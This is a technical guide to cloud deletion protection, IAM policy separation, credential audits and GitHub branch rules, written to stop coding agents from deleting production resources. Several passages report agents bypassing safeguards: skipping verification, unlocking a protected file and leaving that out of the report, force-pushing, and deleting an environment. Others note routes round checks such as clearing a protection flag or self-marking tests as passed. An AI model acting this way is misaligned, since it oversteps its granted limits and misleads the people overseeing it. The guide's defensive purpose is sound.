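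HCP Terraform can also destroy a workspace's resources on a schedule or after a period without changes. HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure resources and delete workspaces* warns that these runs proceed without approval and recommends them only for development environments. Setting them up requires admin permission.

#### An apply role the agent doesn't hold

The permissions on an HCP Terraform workspace determine which of these settings an agent could change for itself. HashiCorp's *Workspace permissions* lists several standard roles, including three that can create plans:

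| Action | Plan role | Write role | Admin role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the full state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply a plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change workspace settings | No | No | Yes |

An agent with the Admin role could turn "Allow destroy plans" back on. An agent with the Write role couldn't, but it could still remove a block and approve the plan that deletes the database. HashiCorp intends the Plan role for people whose changes need someone else's approval, and it suits agents for the same reason. With that role, an agent can edit the configuration, see what Terraform would do and correct its own mistakes, but it can't apply the result or substitute a different state file as Grigorev's agent did.

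Approval is then a form of separate authority, provided the agent can't get that authority another way. HashiCorp warns that state files often contain sensitive information, and the Plan role can read all of the state. If the shop's state includes the database's administrator password, an agent that can connect to the database could log in and delete the tables without using Terraform. HCP Terraform lets administrators define custom roles with less access, such as one that can read only selected values from the state.

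The agent's other credentials matter just as much. If the shop gives the agent the Plan role but leaves the developer's AWS key on the same machine, the agent can send a deletion request straight to RDS, and only AWS can block it.

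## Deletion-protection flags on cloud resources

Many cloud services store deletion protection as a true-or-false flag, and turning it off takes a separate request from the one that deletes the resource.

The deletion-protection flag is set on the cloud resource itself, so an agent can't remove it just by tidying a configuration file on its machine, as it can with Terraform's `prevent_destroy`. But if the agent's credential allows it to modify the resource as well as delete it, the agent can remove the flag with one more API call.

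### Deleting a protected RDS database

Suppose the shop's agent is clearing out unused databases and picks orders-prod by mistake. Deletion protection is on, and the agent's credential allows it to change and delete databases. Deleting orders-prod takes three requests:

| Request | Flag when the request arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `delete-db-instance` | On | Refused |
| `modify-db-instance`, turning the flag off | On | Accepted |
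| `delete-db-instance` | Off | Accepted |

The first and third requests ask for the same thing. RDS accepts the third because the value stored with orders-prod has changed in the meantime. Two conditions have to hold:

deletion goes ahead = credential allows deletion AND flag is off

The second request deletes nothing and, according to AWS, doesn't cause an outage. Customers can keep placing orders and wouldn't notice that the shop's database had lost its protection.

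Unlike the "delete me" prompt, the deletion-protection flag applies in the console, the command line and the API, as AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) explains. Terraform calls the same API, so the flag blocks its deletions too.

### Six services compared

Besides RDS, CloudFormation and Cloud SQL, the next table also covers EC2, Compute Engine and DynamoDB. EC2 is AWS's service for renting virtual servers, which AWS calls instances, and Compute Engine is Google's equivalent. DynamoDB is an AWS database service that stores items in tables. AWS calls the flags on EC2 instances and CloudFormation stacks "termination protection".

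| Resource | Default | Command that clears the flag | Examples of what the flag doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 instance | Off | `modify-instance-attribute` | Some shutdowns from inside the server, scheduled AWS events, Auto Scaling |
| RDS database | On if created in the console, otherwise off | `modify-db-instance` | Data deleted through a database connection |
| DynamoDB table | Off | `update-table` | Items deleted from the table |
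| CloudFormation stack | Off | `update-termination-protection` | Updates that delete part of the stack |
| Compute Engine server | Off | `gcloud compute instances update` | Servers in managed instance groups, which can't have the flag |
| Cloud SQL database | On if created in the console or with Terraform, otherwise off | `gcloud sql instances patch` | Deleted backups, edits, deletion of the whole project |

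RDS and Cloud SQL turn on deletion protection by default for databases created in the console, but not for those an agent creates from a shell, unless the agent adds the option. If the shop has its agent set up a second production database from the command line, that database may be easier to delete than orders-prod, although both hold real orders.

A copy of a database can also have a different deletion-protection setting from the original. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance*, a clone of a Cloud SQL database starts with the same setting as its source. A read replica, a copy that stays up to date and answers queries, has its own setting, which it doesn't inherit from the main database.

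AWS's *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled* describes an automatic check that AWS offers for RDS databases without the flag. The check may report "not applicable" for databases in Aurora, an AWS database product that groups instances into clusters, because in Aurora the flag belongs to the cluster. The check would find a database that an agent had created without protection, or one whose flag a developer had turned off for maintenance and forgotten to turn back on.

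AWS (2023) states that nobody can delete a protected DynamoDB table, whatever their permissions, but an authorised administrator can still change the deletion-protection flag. Classmethod's *皆さん待望の削除保護機能が Amazon DynamoDB でサポートされました*, a Japanese guide to the feature, includes an update command that sets the flag on an existing table. Someone with an administrator's credential may therefore be able to turn the flag off, even though they can't delete the table while it is on.

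### Deletions that the flag doesn't stop

#### Servers that shut down or scale in

The EC2 setting, `DisableApiTermination`, stops people from deleting an instance through the API, including through the console. According to AWS's *Change instance termination protection*, it doesn't prevent deletion when someone shuts down the operating system from inside the instance and the instance's shutdown behaviour is "terminate". If the shop's agent logs in to such a server and shuts it down for the night to save money, AWS will delete the server, though the agent may expect to start it again in the morning.

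EC2 Auto Scaling, which adds and removes servers as demand changes, can also delete a protected instance when the instance is unhealthy or its group needs fewer servers. If an agent reduces a group from ten servers to two, AWS may delete eight without the agent sending a delete request. AWS's *Use instance scale-in protection to control instance termination* describes a separate setting, also off by default, for choosing which instances AWS can remove when a group shrinks.

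Google avoids this conflict by not allowing the flag on servers in a managed instance group, as Google Cloud's *Prevent accidental VM deletion* explains. A team also can't put the flag in an instance template, the saved settings for creating new servers, so it has to set the flag on each server individually.

#### Stacks and projects

The termination protection flag on a CloudFormation stack blocks deletion of the stack but still allows updates. AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted* gives the example of a nested stack, which is a stack inside another one. If the outer stack has termination protection, AWS refuses a request to delete the nested stack directly. But CloudFormation deletes the nested stack if someone updates the outer stack in a way that removes it.

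Removing a resource from a stack's template resembles removing its block from a Terraform configuration. An agent editing the template is probably focused on the intended change, not on deletion, and the stack's flag won't alert it to what the update removes. To protect a database inside the stack, the team also needs to set the flag on the database.

Cloud SQL's deletion-protection flag is set on the database, but Google Cloud still deletes the database if someone deletes the project that contains it. Google has a separate guard against project deletion, called a lien. Google Cloud can also suspend and then delete a protected database because of billing problems.

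#### Data inside a database

A program can manage the shop's database through the RDS API, or it can connect to the database and send SQL commands. RDS checks the deletion-protection flag only when it receives an API request to delete the database, so the flag wouldn't stop an agent from connecting and dropping the "orders" table. The orders would be gone, even though orders-prod would still be running with deletion protection on.

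A flag therefore wouldn't have prevented the accidents with Prisma's reset and shadow-database commands, because those commands deleted data through a database connection. Cloud SQL's flag also doesn't stop anyone from deleting a backup, so an agent told to reduce storage costs could leave the live database alone and delete the copies the shop would need after a mistake.

### Flags added in 2025 and 2026

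Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, added deletion protection to its hosted service in 2025. The flag covers a customer's whole "stack", Grafana's name for the group of monitoring services in an account. According to Grafana Labs' *Deletion protection in Grafana Cloud* (2025), the flag is on by default for new stacks that customers create on the website or with a supported version of Terraform or two similar tools. Stacks that agents create with supported versions of those tools therefore also have the flag on by default.

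Existing stacks kept the flag off so that the new feature wouldn't break anything. When a team upgrades its Terraform provider, Terraform detects that the stack's value is "off" while the new default is "on", and proposes turning the flag on. Grafana Labs recommends applying the change. An agent might instead treat the unexpected difference as an error and set the value to "off" in the configuration, which would remove the difference but leave the stack unprotected.

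AWS added deletion protection for whole Auto Scaling groups in January 2026. A group normally can't be deleted while it has running instances, but the `ForceDelete` parameter overrides this. AWS's *EC2 Auto Scaling Introduces New Mechanisms for Group Deletion Protection* (2026) describes several levels of protection. AWS also began letting administrators write a policy that controls who can use `ForceDelete`. The new flag applies to deleting the group, so a team that wants to keep particular servers when the group shrinks still needs scale-in protection.

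### When one credential can do both

If the agent's credential can both turn off the deletion-protection flag and delete the database, the agent doesn't need separate authority to delete it. The flag can still stop an unintended deletion, because the agent would have to turn the flag off first.

#### Scripts and bulk clean-ups

After losing his database, Grigorev set up a nightly job that restores a fresh copy from a backup and deletes the previous day's copy. If a bug made the job select the production database instead, AWS would reject the deletion because he has turned on deletion protection for that database. The job could delete it only if it were also written to turn protection off first.

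The flag also works when an agent writes a loop to delete 40 databases. If only orders-prod has deletion protection, RDS deletes the other 39 and refuses to delete orders-prod, even if the agent doesn't recognise it as important and the developer doesn't spot it in a long list.

A refusal in a bulk request doesn't always mean that everything survived, however. EC2 accepts one request to delete several instances, which may be in different Availability Zones, meaning separate locations within an AWS region. AWS gives an example with four instances, which looks like this with names from the shop:

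| Server | Zone | Protected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| web-test-1 | A | No | Deleted |
| web-test-2 | A | No | Deleted |
| orders-worker | B | Yes | Kept |
| web-test-3 | B | No | Kept |

AWS reports that the request failed. It keeps web-test-3 because the request included a protected server in the same zone, but it deletes both servers in zone A. An agent that reads only the word "failed" could tell the developer that nothing changed. It should list the servers again before reporting back or trying anything else.

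#### A second action in the log

Turning the flag off is a separate request, and AWS can record it in CloudTrail, its log of API calls. Elastic, a search and security software company, publishes a rule called *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* that checks these records for successful changes that turn the flag off. Elastic wrote the rule to detect attackers with stolen access, who might turn off protection before deleting a database, but it would also detect the same change by an agent.

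The alert is unlikely to prevent the deletion, because an agent can send the next request within seconds. It could still help the shop recover the database, because AWS says that recovery might be possible for up to six days after a deletion request and advises customers to contact support immediately if the deletion was unintended.

The log also makes it easier to understand what happened. A single deletion request could mean that the agent had confused two databases. If the log shows a refusal, a change to the flag and a second deletion request, the agent turned off the protection after being refused. That still doesn't prove the agent knew it was deleting live data.

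### What agents do after a refusal

When an agent's credential can both turn off the flag and delete the resource, the remaining risk depends on how often the agent turns off the flag after a refusal. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong database in one of every 1,000 tasks and turns off the flag after one in five refusals. The flag would reduce accidental deletions to one in 5,000 tasks. If the agent always turned off the flag, the rate would remain one in 1,000.

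The wording of the error may affect that choice. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot instance termination (shutting down)*, EC2 refuses to terminate a protected instance with a message that includes the instruction "Modify its 'disableApiTermination' instance attribute". This is useful to a person who knows that the instance should be terminated, but to an agent in the middle of a task it looks like the next step, much like the Prisma errors that recommended `--force`.

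#### Agents that remove the obstacle

Some agents try to bypass failed checks. In one example from Anthropic, an agent's deployment command failed a check, and the agent reran it with a flag to skip verification. Claude Code's auto mode blocks this because it could affect shared infrastructure. Anthropic was familiar enough with the behaviour to guard against it, but the example doesn't show how common it is.

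Locked files are similar, because an agent with the right access can unlock a file and then edit it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives an example of an agent that had been given a policy on protected files. After an edit was refused, the agent removed the file's protection, made the edit and didn't mention the unlocking in its final report. If an agent turned off deletion protection on orders-prod and didn't report it, the developer might learn about it only from the log.

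In another example, an agent tried several ways to remove a file's protection. When these were refused, it asked for administrator rights, but stopped when the computer required a password it didn't have. It then reported the failure honestly.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examined what agents do when a service that performs security checks stops working. Agents often completed their tasks without the protection. Whenever an agent dropped the protection, it did so in a new response after receiving the error, not through a command already waiting to run. A working deletion flag is different from a broken security service, but both give the agent an error and another chance to decide what to do.

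#### Agents that stop and report

Other agents respond as a careful colleague would. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* also includes examples of agents that came across a locked file, changed nothing and told the user.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested agents on the harmless task of checking how much disk space a server had left. Their credentials worked, but when they connected, the server displayed a notice telling agents not to continue. In one version of the test, the system prompt said the server's owner had authorised the check. Claude Code agents still declined, because they gave the server's notice more weight than the prompt.

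This is encouraging evidence that an agent can stop even when it has the access to finish the task. But the notice included an explicit instruction to stop, whereas the EC2 error message includes the name of the setting to change. The disk-space check was also easy to abandon because little depended on it. The result may not apply to an agent that has spent an hour on a migration and needs to replace one last database.

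#### How persistent agents are

*Permission Denied* (2026) counted how often coding agents ran into restrictions. Under its strict policy, based on guidance from the US standards agency NIST, 675 of 2,051 trials included at least one blocked action. Trials with any network refusals averaged 10.5 of them, while trials with any refusals for insufficient privileges averaged 1.4.

The paper attributes most of the network refusals to persistence. The lower figure for privileges may be a better guide to how agents respond to a refused deletion, and it suggests that they don't usually keep hitting that kind of restriction. But the counts don't show whether an agent gave up or found another route. An agent that turned off a deletion flag could delete the database after a single refusal, whereas repeating the blocked request would leave the database unharmed.

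These results show that both responses occur, and that a team can't rely on the agent to stop. They don't provide a rate for the calculation above, because none of them come from agents facing a deletion-protection flag on a cloud database.

A true-or-false flag also doesn't record why protection is on. The agent can see that orders-prod is protected, but not whether someone turned protection on because the database holds live orders or the console did it by default. Default protection covers more databases, but it also means that many of the refusals an agent meets will be for disposable databases. A team can record the reason in a label on the database or in the agent's standing instructions, but the agent still has to find it and follow it. The agents that Hu and colleagues tested often went ahead despite a warning in the project's files.

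## Who may turn deletion protection off

An agent can't delete a protected database if it has permission to delete databases but not to turn off deletion protection. Many cloud services let a team grant one permission without the other. In this table, the database orders-prod has deletion protection on, and orders-test has it off.

| May delete | May turn protection off | orders-prod | orders-test |
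|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Can delete it in two steps | Can delete it |
| Yes | No | Can't delete it | Can delete it |
| No | Yes | Can't delete it, but can leave it unprotected | Can't delete it |
| No | No | Can't delete it | Can't delete it |

An agent that clears out test databases needs only the delete permission. If it tries to delete orders-prod by mistake, deletion protection blocks the request, and the agent can't turn the protection off. If the developer turns it off for maintenance, the agent can delete orders-prod until she turns it back on.

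An agent that can turn off deletion protection but can't delete anything can still remove the protection that would have stopped another agent's mistake. Suppose one agent adjusts database settings and another removes unused databases. The first turns off protection on orders-prod, and a week later the second deletes the database by mistake, although neither agent had both permissions.

### A policy for EC2 servers

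On AWS, deleting an EC2 server requires permission for `ec2:TerminateInstances`, and turning off its termination protection requires permission for `ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute`. The latter also covers many other settings, such as the server's size, so taking it away entirely would block a lot of ordinary work. But according to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2*, a policy can test which attribute a request would change. An administrator could attach a policy like this to the agent's role:

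```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
          "ec2:Attribute": "DisableApiTermination"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first two lines of the statement deny requests to change attributes. `Resource` applies the denial to every server in the account. `Condition` limits it to requests that change `DisableApiTermination`, the attribute that controls termination protection. The comparison ignores case because AWS spells the name with a capital D in its instructions and a lowercase one in its error message.

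The policy grants no permissions, so the agent still needs other policies for its normal work. An explicit deny overrides any allow, so an administrator who later gives the role broad access to EC2 won't accidentally undo the denial. The policy also stops the agent from turning protection on for an existing server, but the agent can still turn it on when launching a new one.

A team could add `InstanceInitiatedShutdownBehavior` to the condition's values so that the agent can't change what happens when someone shuts a server down from inside.

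This policy adapts an example in AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2* that stops users from changing the description of a server image. A team should test the adapted version before relying on it, because a condition that never matches blocks nothing and doesn't produce an error. AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a test user, waiting five minutes for it to take effect, and sending requests as dry runs, which check only the caller's permissions. If the test user otherwise has full access to EC2, the results should be:

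| Dry run | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Turn termination protection off | `UnauthorizedOperation` |
| Change the server's size | `DryRunOperation`, meaning AWS would have allowed it |
| Terminate an unprotected test server | `DryRunOperation` |

The team should also test the tools that its agents use. *Disable_api_termination not honored on destroy of AWS EC2 instance*, a user's post on HashiCorp's forum, reports that the console and the AWS command-line tool refused to terminate a protected server, but `terraform destroy` didn't honour the flag. The output in the post doesn't explain the difference. Terraform may have turned protection off before it sent the deletion, if the user's credential allowed both actions. If so, a working rule that denied permission to turn protection off would have blocked the first action and left the server protected.

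### RDS allows only a broader denial

RDS policies can't single out deletion protection. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon RDS* lists what a policy can check when someone modifies a database, including its engine, storage size and tags, and whether RDS manages the administrator's password. Deletion protection isn't on the list, so to keep an agent from turning it off, an administrator has to deny `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, which covers all the database's settings.

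The administrator can limit that denial to particular databases. If it applies only to orders-prod, the agent can still resize and reconfigure the test databases. But someone else will have to add storage to orders-prod or move its maintenance window.

The broader denial also blocks other changes that an agent could use to cause serious damage without deleting the database. The same permission lets a caller shorten how long RDS keeps automated backups or set a new administrator password.

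The denial also has to cover `rds:ModifyDBCluster` for Aurora, where the flag belongs to the cluster. Backups have their own delete permissions, so an agent that can't modify orders-prod might still be able to delete its snapshots unless the administrator denies backup deletion separately.

#### Choosing databases by name or tag

A policy can identify a protected resource by name or by tag. If it lists orders-prod by name, someone has to update the policy whenever the shop creates another production database. With tags, one policy can cover every database tagged "production", including future ones, as long as someone remembers to tag them.

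AWS describes a policy of this kind for EC2, which lets users terminate any server except those tagged `environment=production`. It warns that such a policy should also stop users from changing tags, because anyone who can change a server's tags can get around the restriction. An agent might do so unintentionally, for instance while standardising the shop's tags. In RDS, the permissions that control tag changes are `rds:AddTagsToResource` and `rds:RemoveTagsFromResource`.

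### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud has a separate permission, `compute.instances.setDeletionProtection`, for changing deletion protection on a Compute Engine server. A team can create a custom role that includes `compute.instances.delete` but leaves this one out. Google's ready-made administrator role for these servers includes both, so an agent with that role can turn protection off and then delete the server. Cloud SQL is more like RDS in that one permission, `cloudsql.instances.update`, covers deletion protection and most other settings.

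Google Cloud also requires separate permissions to delete a project (`resourcemanager.projects.delete`) and to remove a lien from it (`resourcemanager.projects.updateLiens`). A project's owner has both. Google offers a narrow role for managing liens, which a company can give to an administrator who doesn't work on the project.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, stores protection as a separate object called a lock. There are two kinds:

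- **Delete lock:** people can read and change the resource but not delete it.
- **Read-only lock:** people can't change or delete the resource.

A team can put a lock on a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, and everything inside inherits it. A lock applies to all users, whatever their role, until someone removes it.

The built-in Owner and User Access Administrator roles can remove locks. The Contributor role can't, although it can create, change and delete most kinds of resource. An agent with the Contributor role can therefore delete unlocked databases but not locked ones, and the team doesn't have to write a policy to enforce this. An agent with the Owner role can remove the lock and then delete the database.

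A read-only lock gives more protection but can cause unexpected failures. On a storage account, for example, it blocks requests to list the access keys, so programs that fetch their keys this way stop working. Neither lock protects the data inside a resource from someone who connects to it directly.

The table compares the permissions for each service:

| Resource | To delete it | To turn protection off | How far a team can separate them |
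|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 server | `ec2:TerminateInstances` | `ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute` | A policy can deny changes to one attribute |
| RDS database | `rds:DeleteDBInstance` | `rds:ModifyDBInstance` | A policy has to deny all modifications |
| Compute Engine server | `compute.instances.delete` | `compute.instances.setDeletionProtection` | Separate permissions |
| Google Cloud project | `resourcemanager.projects.delete` | `resourcemanager.projects.updateLiens` | Separate permissions |
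| Azure resource | The delete action for that type of resource | `Microsoft.Authorization/locks/delete` | Separate permissions |

### Denials that an account administrator can't lift

An agent with an administrator's role could edit the policies in the shop's AWS account. To prevent this, a company with several accounts can group them into an organisation and set central limits, which AWS calls service control policies. These apply to everyone in the accounts they cover, including administrators, and nobody can remove them from inside those accounts. They don't restrict the organisation's central management account, so a company shouldn't let agents work there.

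AWS's *Elective controls with preventive behavior* includes a policy of this kind for S3, AWS's file storage service. It blocks everyone from changing the rules for when stored files expire, except a role used by AWS's account-management service and any other roles the company lists. If the shop kept its logs in S3 and an agent was asked to make debug logs expire sooner, this policy would stop the agent from shortening the life of every log.

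The company could apply the EC2 policy from earlier to all its accounts in the same way, with an exception for a single role, "protection-admin". An agent with full administrator rights in the shop's account then couldn't turn off termination protection unless its own role could assume protection-admin or change who may assume it.

Central policies can only test the same conditions as ordinary ones. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)* has a policy that prevents people from creating any storage volume type except gp3, but AWS warns that it can't stop someone from converting an existing gp3 volume to another type. For RDS, a central policy would still have to deny all modifications to orders-prod to prevent someone from turning off its deletion protection.

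### Requiring a code or a second person

A policy can also require multi-factor authentication (MFA), such as a code from a phone. AWS's *Amazon EC2* gives an example policy that allows every EC2 action but denies stopping or terminating a server unless the caller has used MFA. A team could apply the same condition to turning off deletion protection.

Some requests made without MFA don't include any information about it, so a policy that denies only requests marked "MFA: false" lets them through. AWS warns against this version. A safe policy also denies requests where the information is missing.

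A developer enters an MFA code once and receives temporary credentials that AWS treats as authenticated with MFA, so she doesn't need a new code for each request. If she does this in the environment where her agent runs, the agent can later use those credentials without asking her. A policy can reduce this risk by limiting how many seconds may have passed since she entered the code, but keeping the credentials out of the agent's environment is safer.

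With multi-party approval, one person requests a change and someone else has to approve it. AWS Managed Services, which runs parts of a customer's AWS systems, handles changes to termination protection as formal requests. AWS's *EC2 Instance Stack* lists AWS's approval as required and the customer's as not required, with an expected duration of 10 minutes. It also describes the change as automated, so AWS may approve it without a person considering whether the server should lose its protection.

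When an agent asks to turn off deletion protection, the approval has to come from someone whose account the agent can't use. If a developer can approve her own requests and the agent works in her signed-in browser, the agent could approve its own request. People can also approve requests out of habit, so the request should show what is at stake, as in "Turn off protection on orders-prod, which took 412 orders today", and not just a server ID.

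### The Kiro outage at AWS

An AWS outage in December 2025 showed the damage a role with unexpectedly broad permissions can do. According to The Standard, citing the Financial Times, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system used by customers. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

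Amazon disputed the story. It said that the interruption was brief and limited to one of its 39 regions, where it affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS. It also said that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In a passage quoted by The Stack, the company said the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

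The Financial Times reported at least two outages, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* names Amazon Q Developer as the other tool involved. But Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

User error and AI could both have contributed to the outage, though Amazon attributes it to user error and not AI. If the newspaper's account is right, the agent chose to delete the environment and had a role that permitted it. An engineer with the same role might never have considered deleting the environment. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the outage. It isn't clear that separating the two permissions would have, because neither Amazon nor the newspaper mentions a deletion-protection flag.

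According to The Decoder, the AI tools reportedly had the same access as human operators, and AWS didn't require peer review before the incidents. Amazon then made it mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for the afternoon and she then starts an agent, nobody has reviewed what the agent does with that access.

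Amazon gave a similar explanation for a 2026 failure that it acknowledged involved AI. Nolan quotes the company as saying its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have".

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement method in them assumes an honest policy author and that none addresses errors in the policy itself. A team therefore needs its own way to check what a role actually allows before an agent uses it.

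### Auditing an agent's credential

To find out whether an agent can turn protection off, a team has to consider what its credential allows and what else it could obtain with that access. The audit has four steps:

1. List everything the agent's credential may do.
2. Add everything it would gain from roles it can assume, policies it can edit, pipelines it can trigger and credentials it can read.
3. Repeat step 2 with the longer list until a round adds nothing new.
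4. Check whether the list includes turning protection off.

If R₀ is the original list, each round produces a new one:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ + everything that Rₙ lets the agent obtain

The audit ends when Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ. It always ends, because an account has a limited number of roles, policies, pipelines and credentials.

#### The shop's account

Suppose the shop's agent uses a role called "shop-agent". The role can list and delete databases, but a policy denies it permission to modify orders-prod. It can also assume a role called "reports" and start the shop's deployment pipeline. It can't edit any policies. The audit goes like this:

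| Round | What the agent can reach | What that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The shop-agent role | List and delete databases, assume "reports", start the pipeline |
| 1 | The "reports" role | Read the files in an archive |
| 1 | The pipeline | Produce a Terraform plan, which a person must approve before the pipeline applies it |
| 2 | A key for a user called "maintenance", in an old settings file in the archive | Modify any database, including orders-prod |
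| 3 | Nothing new | Nothing |

The final list includes turning off protection on orders-prod, although the shop-agent role can't do this by itself. The denial is attached to shop-agent, so when the agent uses the maintenance key, AWS checks the maintenance user's policies instead. A central policy denying the change to everyone except protection-admin would have blocked the maintenance key too.

The simplest fix is to revoke the key and repeat the audit. Round 2 then adds nothing, and the agent can no longer turn protection off. Deleting the file isn't enough, because there may be other copies.

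Credentials for connecting to the database were left in Wisp's project folder, so a forgotten key is a realistic problem. An audit should record database passwords too, even though they don't let the agent change a deletion protection flag.

#### What an audit can miss

Pipelines are harder to assess than roles because what they do depends on who controls their instructions. The shop's pipeline is safe to trigger because a person approves each plan. But if the agent can change the pipeline's definition file without review, it could remove the approval step. The audit should then add everything the pipeline's credential can do to the list of what the agent can do.

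The rest of the audit may be unnecessary if the agent has permission to edit policies. An agent that can attach any policy to its own role can give itself every permission that the account and the company's central policies allow.

An agent on a developer's laptop can often access more than its assigned role suggests. The team should look for keys in settings files and environment variables, and for command-line tools and browser windows where the developer is already signed in. If one agent can start another, the team should check their combined permissions, because one agent could turn off deletion protection and the other could then delete the database.

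The result shows what the agent could do, but not how likely it is to do it. Most agents would probably never look for a key in the archive. But a search for an old setting could turn up the key, and an agent that has just been refused may try it. The result also goes out of date whenever someone adds a role, changes a pipeline or saves a new key.

### Routine work and temporary access

Separating the permissions can slow people down. If the developer needs to replace orders-prod during an outage, she may have to wait for someone with the right role. Teams that find the restrictions tiresome may give everyone a broader role, which gives agents that role too.

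The separation delays more of the team's work on RDS than on EC2. On EC2, the policy blocks changes to one attribute that people rarely need to change, while on RDS it blocks every modification to a production database. The team can reduce the delays by leaving test databases out of the policy and making production changes through a pipeline that requires a person's approval.

Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, in which researchers found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and having it stop repeatedly for approval. Separate permissions avoid that choice for deletions, because the agent can delete unprotected databases without asking and needs a person only for the protected ones.

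The usual answer to the objection is short-lived elevated access. Nobody holds the permission to turn protection off all the time. The developer requests it for a stated reason, a colleague approves it, and it expires. For a planned deletion of an old production database, the steps might be:

1. The developer requests a role that can modify only that database, for 20 minutes.
2. A colleague checks the name and that a recent backup exists, and approves the request.
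3. She turns protection off and deletes the database herself.
4. The role expires.

If this happens once a week, the permission exists for 20 of the week's 10,080 minutes, or about 0.2% of the time. The risk may not fall by the same amount, because somebody is deleting databases during those minutes and could choose the wrong one. But an agent that misreads a request at any other time can't turn protection off.

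The developer should use the temporary role somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a separate browser profile or another machine. If she loads it into the terminal where the agent is working, the agent also has the permission for those 20 minutes.

Agents can also receive temporary permissions. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that addresses "lingering authority", where an agent keeps a permission after finishing the part of the job that needed it. PORTICO gives the agent a token for each subtask and revokes it when the subtask ends. If the shop's agent had to resize orders-prod and then clear out unused databases, it would lose the resize permission before starting the second subtask. On RDS, though, the permission to resize a database also covers deletion protection, so the agent could still turn the flag off during the first subtask.

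Changes made with the role remain after it expires. If the developer turns protection off for maintenance and her role expires before she turns it back on, orders-prod stays unprotected, and she needs another approval to fix it. AWS's automatic check for unprotected databases can detect this.

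## Protected branches, rulesets and administrator bypass

GitHub can refuse to delete or overwrite a branch, much as RDS refuses to delete a protected database. The check runs on GitHub's server, so it covers every program that pushes code. But some accounts can bypass or change the rules, and an agent may be using one of them.

Say the shop's website runs from a branch called "main". Developers write code on separate feature branches. To merge one into main, they open a pull request, a GitHub page that lists the proposed changes and lets colleagues comment on, approve and merge them.

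### What GitHub checks when a push arrives

To protect main, an administrator writes a branch protection rule for it. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes what the server then checks, including:

- **Deletion:** GitHub refuses to delete the branch unless the rule allows it.
- **Rewritten history:** GitHub refuses force pushes unless the rule allows them, because they can remove colleagues' commits or put unapproved ones in their place.
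- **Reviews:** if the rule requires them, changes can reach main only through a pull request with enough approvals from people who have write access.
- **Tests:** if the rule requires status checks, which are usually automated tests, they have to pass (or report that they were skipped or neutral) before the changes go in.

The first two checks are on by default in a new rule, and an administrator has to turn on the others.

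Anyone with write access can set the result of a status check, so an agent with that access could mark its own tests as passed. An administrator can prevent this by accepting results only from a chosen app. Anyone with write access can also dismiss a reviewer's request for changes, unless an administrator restricts who may do so.

Many teams also run checks on the developer's own machine with Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs before a commit or a push. A hook could refuse every push to main, but Git has an option to skip it, and a fresh copy of the repository doesn't include it automatically. An agent that runs Git can use that option or edit the script, whereas it can't edit the check on GitHub's server without the right permission.

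A developer writing for Karakun (2026) describes how Claude, after its push to an unprotected branch was rejected, retried with plain `--force` instead of fetching and inspecting the server's commits. Nothing was lost, because the push replaced only Claude's own earlier commit. The developer had deliberately left the branches unprotected because they belonged to personal projects, but now ranks branch protection first among three recommended safeguards.

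### Classic rules and rulesets

GitHub has two systems for protecting branches, classic branch protection rules and the newer rulesets, which are named lists of rules. The table draws on GitHub's pages on protected branches and *About rulesets*.

| | Classic rules | Rulesets |
|---|---|---|
| Several cover the same branch | Only one applies | All apply |
| Repository administrators | Exempt unless a setting says otherwise | Bound unless they are on the bypass list |
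| Where a team can set them | The repository | The repository or the whole organisation |
| Who can view the active rules | People who manage the repository | Anyone who can read the repository |

When several rulesets disagree, GitHub applies the strictest version of each rule. Suppose the shop's repository has a ruleset that requires one approval and passing tests, and the shop's organisation has another that requires two approvals and blocks force pushes. A change to main then needs passing tests, nobody can force a push, and:

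approvals needed = max(1, 2) = 2

Rulesets combine with classic rules in the same way. Each ruleset has its own bypass list, so a developer on the repository ruleset's list still needs two approvals.

#### Three kinds of bypass

An administrator can put roles, teams and GitHub Apps on a bypass list. An app, in this sense, is a program with its own identity on GitHub. GitHub (2026) later added individual users to the choices for repository-level rulesets. Each entry on the list has one of three settings:

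| Setting | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Always allow | Pushing or merging in spite of the rules |
| For pull requests only | Merging in spite of the rules, but only through a pull request |
| Exempt | Working as if the ruleset didn't exist |

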